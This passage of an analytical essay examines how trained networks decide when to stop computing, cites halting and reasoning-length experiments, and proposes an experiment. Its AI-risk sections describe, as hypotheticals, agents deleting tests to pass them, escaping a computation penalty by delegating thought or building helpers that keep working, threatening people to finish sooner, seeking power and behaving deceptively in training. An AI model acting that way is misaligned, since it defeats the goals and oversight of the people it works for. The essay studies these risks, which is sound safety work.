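Networks trained with adaptive computation time did no better than chance on the longer lists. They may have stopped too early, or they may have learned a method that doesn't work on longer lists at any number of steps. In the second case, more steps would not have helped, so stopping early would have been right.

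Adaptive computation time does not fail this way in every setting. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues trained image networks with the same halting method and a penalty on steps. One task was to decide whether two dots lie on the same winding path, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The networks trained on paths of 9, 14 and 18 segments. The best type of network was then 93% accurate on paths of 21 segments and 86% on paths of 24. It usually stopped after four to six steps on the shortest paths and took about nine on the two unfamiliar lengths.

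The same type of network, trained on mazes of up to 15×15 squares, solved 87% of 19×19 mazes and 50% of 25×25 mazes. It took more steps when the route was longer. Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that stopped a different network when its hidden state had almost stopped changing. On the longer paths, that network did no better than guessing, although the difference between the networks may partly explain this.

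These networks were penalized in training for taking steps, and they took more steps when the task required more. A network that stops when the path is complete would behave the same way. To test whether stopping depends on the balance between the benefit of more steps and the penalty, researchers would need paths too faint to follow at any number of steps. A maximizer should stop early on these.

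RL-Halting allows a more direct comparison between the number of steps a network ran and the best number it could have run, although its training didn't penalize extra steps. Kuo and colleagues trained looped transformers on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. They compared each network's accuracy at its own stopping points with the accuracy it would have had if it had always stopped at a loop that gave the correct output, when there was one. The gap was 5.8 percentage points for binary addition, 4.3 for a task about nested structure, 5.3 for listing the distinct symbols in a sequence and 1.9 for copying. On addition, a network that always ran 20 loops had a gap of 16.4 points.

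Choosing the wrong number of loops explained only a small part of the network's errors. On addition, accuracy was 39.2% with the network's own choice and 45.0% with the best choice picked in hindsight, so more than half the sums came out wrong at every number of loops tried. The 5.8-point gap also partly reflects differences in how the two figures were obtained. On a 60-digit sum, the hindsight search could go up to 62 loops, while the network could use at most 30. Kuo and colleagues add that the two averages come from partly different sets of runs.

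The likely number of loops rose smoothly with the number of digits, which again rules out a fixed count. The network might have been tracking its progress, or it might have learned that longer inputs need more loops. Either would fit a maximizer that isn't penalized for extra loops.

The results were much less stable when Kuo and colleagues trained the halting rule in the style of PonderNet. With the best number of loops for each sum, accuracy on the longer sums averaged 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs, compared with 45.0% and 2.7 points for RL-Halting. Since these figures assume the best stopping point, the networks differed in the method of addition they had learned, not just in when they stopped. Networks with the same objective, architecture and training lengths can therefore behave very differently on longer inputs, so it is risky to infer their halting disposition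 from the objective.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

No existing study varies every factor on which the three accounts differ. Harder benchmarks usually slow the improvement from reasoning and also lower the best accuracy a model can reach, and most of the models faced no penalty for using more tokens. A better experiment would train one model and vary three things independently: the penalty per token, how quickly reasoning improves the answer, and the highest chance of success that any amount of reasoning can achieve.

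Researchers could do this with computer-generated calculations. They could slow the model's progress by using larger numbers, so that each step takes more tokens. They could halve the highest possible chance of success by making the answer depend on a coin flip that the problem doesn't reveal. The model would still have to finish the calculation, but it could then only guess between two answers. The prompt would state the penalty per token, and the reward would subtract it for every token, without a cap, whether the answer was right or wrong.

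If the chance of success follows the curve used earlier to compare the two rules, but with a ceiling of $A$ instead of 0.8, the priced optimum is

$$n^*=s\ln\frac{A}{c\,s}$$

The starting point is $A=1$, the quick problem's $s=4{,}000$ and a penalty of $c=0.00001$ per token. There, a maximizer and a model with an aspiration level of 0.96 both stop after about 12,900 tokens. Halving the speed of progress doubles $s$. The table also includes a model that always writes the same amount on problems that look alike.

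| Change from the starting point | Priced optimum | Aspiration level of 0.96 | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,900 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| Half the price | 15,600 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| Half the speed | 20,200 | 25,800 | 12,900 |
| Half the ceiling | 10,100 | never stops | 12,900 |
| Half the price and half the ceiling | 12,900 | never stops | 12,900 |

Lowering the ceiling is the most useful change because it makes a maximizer stop sooner and a satisficer continue for longer. A satisficer whose standard falls over time would eventually stop, but still later than under the starting settings. The last row is a stricter test because the priced optimum depends only on the ratio of the ceiling to the price, so halving both should leave it unchanged. If a model merely wrote less when it saw a hidden coin flip and more when the token price was low, the two effects would be unlikely to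 cancel exactly.

Real habits are more complicated than reasoning for a fixed length. A model could memorize how long to reason for each combination of price, speed and ceiling, so training should include only some combinations and testing should use the rest. Researchers could also change the first word of the reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did. If this change moves the stopping point as much as halving the price does, habit has a large influence even in a model that responds to the price in the right direction.

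The test works even if progress doesn't follow this exact curve. Researchers could use Zhou and colleagues' formula to measure the value of continuing, by forcing an answer at many points and sampling continuations from each. They could also block the end-of-reasoning marker to see what the model would have gained by writing past its own stopping point. If the model stops at the optimum set by the token penalty, the gain from those extra tokens should be smaller than the penalty for them, at every penalty level, including levels not used in training.

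DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash accepts an effort level tied to a penalty per token, so researchers could try much of this on it now. But its length penalty is capped, and the model learned its final behavior by imitating other models. The result would be easier to interpret in a small model trained from the start with a known penalty per token and no cap.

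## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

How a network decides to stop matters to arguments about AI risk because hard optimization can do serious damage when the goal is slightly wrong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models this with people who care about many features of the world but give a machine a goal, the proxy, that includes only some of them. If resources are limited and the machine gets the best possible score on the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could raise its score by trading away more of that feature for one the proxy includes.

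In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The world starts with 3 of each, a total of 6. A machine that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it leaves beauty alone for as long as it can, the total first rises to 6.58, with happiness at 3.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty, and the total is back to 6 by the time happiness reaches 4. A machine that stopped when happiness reached 3.5 would leave people better off than one that went on to the maximum.

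A system that stops at "good enough" seems safer than one that maximizes a proxy score, but someone has to choose where it stops, and the proxy doesn't show where the damage begins. Neth discusses "chill optimization", in which people let the machine run and stop it when things get worse. They have to notice the decline, which is difficult if the effects are delayed or hard to measure, and the machine must not prevent them from switching it off. A learned halting rule is a poor substitute for this oversight, because it was trained with the same score, which may be flawed.

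### If restraint depends on a price

When the price of a ticket falls a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, the ticket machine's best threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Suppose the tickets are plans, and the 1% of plans that score above 0.99 do so by exploiting a flaw in the goal. An agent that takes the first plan to reach a threshold $z$, where $z$ is at most 0.99, chooses one of these with probability

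$$\frac{0.01}{1-z}$$

| Price of examining a plan | Best threshold | Average number of plans examined | Chance of choosing a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

The agent maximizes the same thing in every row, so its restraint when the penalty on computation is high is no evidence of how it will act when the penalty is low. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the penalty, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two. Taylor et al. (2016) argue similarly that many AI systems optimize mildly only because they lack resources and ability, and that this mildness becomes harder to rely on as the systems improve.

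Most trained networks learn when to stop from the penalty on computation in their training objective, so cheaper hardware doesn't change their behavior by itself. It would if developers responded by training the next model with a lower penalty, or if users chose a higher effort setting.

Experiments with language models show the same danger in examining more options. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which a program draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a proxy for the true reward. In one set of tests, the proxy matched the true reward except among the answers it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the true reward of the chosen answer eventually fell. From around 50 answers on, a method that selected less aggressively earned about 10% more true reward than always keeping the top-scoring answer, even when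 the proxy and the true reward differed only on the top 5% of answers.

A penalty on thinking helps only if harmful plans are hard to find. If 1% of plans are harmful but score no higher than the others, the agent chooses a harmful one 1% of the time, however large the penalty is. Some harmful plans are the easiest to think of. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, which takes less thought than repairing the program. A larger penalty could make that choice more likely. Kinniment expects that in practice the penalty would also cover the computation needed to carry out a plan, and so would favor simple, fast plans, which could still have large effects.

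### A price that partly protects itself

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* makes an optimistic case for penalizing agents for thinking. Engineers will probably specify the penalty badly, and some of the highest-scoring plans will get around it. But an agent penalized for searching tends to take the first acceptable plan, so it is less likely to find those plans. Even a badly specified penalty therefore gives some protection against plans that exploit flaws in the penalty or in the rest of the goal.

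Kinniment's example is an agent that can delegate its thinking to a place where the penalty doesn't apply. Until it delegates, the penalty still applies to its search. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is to delegate, and that plan has the highest score. With a penalty of 0.02 per plan, the agent chooses it in only 0.5% of decisions, whereas an agent with no penalty would always find it.

However, a single escape ends the restraint, because the agent is no longer penalized for thinking. If the chance of escape stays the same at every decision, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually. At 0.5% per decision, it is more likely than not to have escaped after about 140 decisions. A partial escape also makes a full one more likely. If the agent moves half its thinking elsewhere, its penalty for thinking falls to 0.01, its threshold rises to 0.86, and its chance of choosing full delegation rises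 to 0.7%. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden changes from mild to extreme behavior, and doesn't expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents mild.

The argument also assumes that the agent weighs the penalty. If training has given a network a threshold but no representation of the penalty, the penalty provides none of this protection, but the network also has no reason to look for a way around it.

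Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2019 to penalize time instead of thought. The AI chooses a time $T$ at which to finish, and its goal is to maximize

$$U(T)-\lambda T$$

where $U(T)$ measures how good the state of the world is at that time and $\lambda$ is the price of time. $U$ has an upper and a lower limit, so there is a point after which continuing can't pay:

$$T_{\max}=\frac{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

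If $U$ runs from 0 to 1 and each day subtracts 0.01, the AI never works for more than 100 days. Linsefors prefers physical time to a count of computing operations because the AI can't avoid a time penalty by delegating the work. Time is also much easier to define than the AI's overall impact on the world.

Critics of the proposal pointed out that a deadline rewards haste. Suppose the AI needs a part that normally takes 20 days to arrive, but could get it in two days by threatening people. Ordering the part scores 0.80, while making threats scores 0.98. Another objection is that the AI still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so its search isn't mild. It could also build a second AI that keeps working after the first has finished. Linsefors suggested adding a reward for the AI and all its helpers being off at time $T$, but found no good definition of "off" that didn't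 rely on human judgment.

### If the network has an aspiration level

An agent with a true aspiration level doesn't become more demanding when computation takes fewer resources. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that such an agent may still be dangerous, because if it can rewrite itself, it can reach its target by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer of the same quantity does at least as well on average as a satisficer, so the rewrite meets the target whenever the satisficer's own plan would. If rewriting is easy and the plan is complicated, the satisficer may well rewrite itself.

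A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expectation to nine and meets her target.

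Other commenters replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time, because she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer already. But that is true only when the best strategy is the only one that meets the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could also keep her plan to accept the nine.

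Another reply was that Armstrong had put the aspiration level in the wrong place. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the agent, it gains nothing by becoming an agent that wants as many as possible. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much it can gain. The limit doesn't make it safe, as Arbital explains. An AI that only wants at least one pink car still prefers a 0.9999 chance of having painted one to a 0.999 chance, and may use enormous resources to become slightly more certain.

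A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success removes the pressure to be more certain, but still permits extreme plans. As Arbital points out, a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes. The outcome therefore depends on which acceptable plan the agent considers first. Taylor et al. describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. In Neth's example, an agent with a happiness target of 3.5 accepts the world with a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty.

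Satisficers can also build maximizers without changing themselves. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not stable, because a satisficer accepts its own way of choosing but may also accept a maximizer's. Kinniment suggests that an agent maximizing its results minus a penalty for thinking might be more stable, because a limited search already serves its goal. That advantage disappears if the agent can build a helper whose thinking the penalty doesn't cover.

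These arguments apply most directly to agents that can change themselves or start other programs. A reasoning model that stops when it is confident enough in an answer may pose neither danger while it solves a math problem. But if it acts through a computer, it could be very confident in an extreme plan, because its aspiration level for confidence only limits how long it thinks.

### Designing agents around aspirations

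Jobst Heitzig and colleagues in the SatisfIA project, which began work on AI safety in 2023, respond by changing what the agent aims for. In their simplest design, the agent has to make the expected amount of something equal to a target. If it only had to reach at least the target, it could still maximize.

The agent uses a model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action. It picks one action expected to give no more than the target and another expected to give no less, then chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average equal the target. For example, an agent that wants four apples on average, at a market that sells packs of three, could buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. After seeing what happens, the agent adjusts the target for the next step. Heitzig and colleagues prove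 that this method hits the target on average if the target is achievable and the world model is correct.

Hitting a target on average doesn't make the agent safe. If its task were to restore the Earth's average temperature, it could meet the target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The design's advantage is that many plans usually meet a target, while few achieve a maximum. Engineers can therefore use other criteria to choose among the plans, such as how much each would change the world.

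Simple criteria have not worked well. In one example, the agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One rule, meant to keep its remaining targets moderate, made it harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep its daily harvests moderate, made it wait and then harvest the maximum at the end. Neither rule involved looking ahead, and the team is developing criteria that do.

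A commenter on Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* objected that the idea of an agent that optimizes nothing is incoherent, because the choices of anyone who avoids trading in circles at a loss fit some utility function. Heitzig and colleagues call an agent a maximizer only if it chooses by searching for the maximum of a function. Without that restriction, every agent would count as a maximizer, just as any homeowner's threshold is optimal for some hidden dislike of waiting.

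The project offers little reassurance about networks that learn when to stop. Under its working assumptions, engineers must write the decision rule by hand instead of letting it emerge from training, which excludes an agent that consists of a single large network. Heitzig and colleagues also leave aside, for now, the possibility that their agent will cause another agent to maximize.

### If the network stops by habit

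If a network stops computing by habit, optimists about AI risk have an argument they wouldn't have if it stopped because computation was expensive. The network isn't trying to reach an optimum, so cheaper computation doesn't make it more demanding, and it has no reason to seek more computing power in order to compute for longer. This fits Turner's argument that a trained network need not pursue reward.

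If a model stops computing out of learned habit, its restraint on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee restraint on unfamiliar ones. The habit can fail when the features it depends on change. For example, changing a single opening word made one distilled model reason about three times as long. A maximizer with a known penalty for computation would at least have a reason to stop when more computation brought too little benefit.

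A system also doesn't need to maximize to gain power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If we assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways, a maximizer survives in four of the six cases, or two thirds. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5 also survives two thirds of the time on average. Two of the three outcomes involve surviving, so more goals favor survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this for any decision method that can be redirected often enough by changing its goal.

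One of their exceptions is a "stubborn" rule that takes the same action whatever the goal, which resembles a rigid habit. But they apply the condition to the training process, not the trained network. A network that runs entirely on habit can therefore have habits that gain or keep power, if training with most goals would have produced such habits. The theorem shows a tendency across possible goals. It doesn't give a probability of disaster, because it doesn't measure how likely developers are to choose a bad goal.

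### The search that a halting rule doesn't limit

A halting rule limits the search that a network does while it works on a problem, but not training, which is a separate search over possible networks.

In a simple example, 1,000 networks each propose one fixed plan without searching. The plans are drawn at random from the same plans as before, and developers keep the network whose plan scores highest. That network uses almost no computation when it runs, but it is more than 99.99% likely to propose one of the flawed plans that score above 0.99. An agent that did its own search, with a penalty of 0.02 for each plan it examined, would choose a flawed plan only 5% of the time. Gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random, but it can also put the results of a long search into a network that answers quickly.

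The protective effect Kinniment describes is therefore absent during training. Kinniment's agent might overlook a way around the penalty because searching for one takes a lot of computation, but penalizing the network's computation doesn't make the training algorithm search less. A search of this kind produced the networks in Graves's work that lowered their penalty without saving steps.

Developers can add another search after training by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If the score is flawed, picking from 100 answers is much more likely than drawing one to produce an answer that scores higher than it should, even if the model stops after 1,000 tokens every time. In that case, the number of answers matters more than the halting rule.

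A penalty on computation could still affect which networks training finds. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* argues that penalizing the computation used during training disfavors deceptive programs, which behave well in training to pursue their own objectives later, because deception takes extra computation. However, on some tasks, even the fastest program may be one that learns for itself and may be deceptive. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns more generally that when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the safety properties of the training objective may not carry over to it. A developer who penalizes computation to make a model restrained therefore still has to test whether the trained model is restrained, including on tasks where a harmful plan is the quickest to find.
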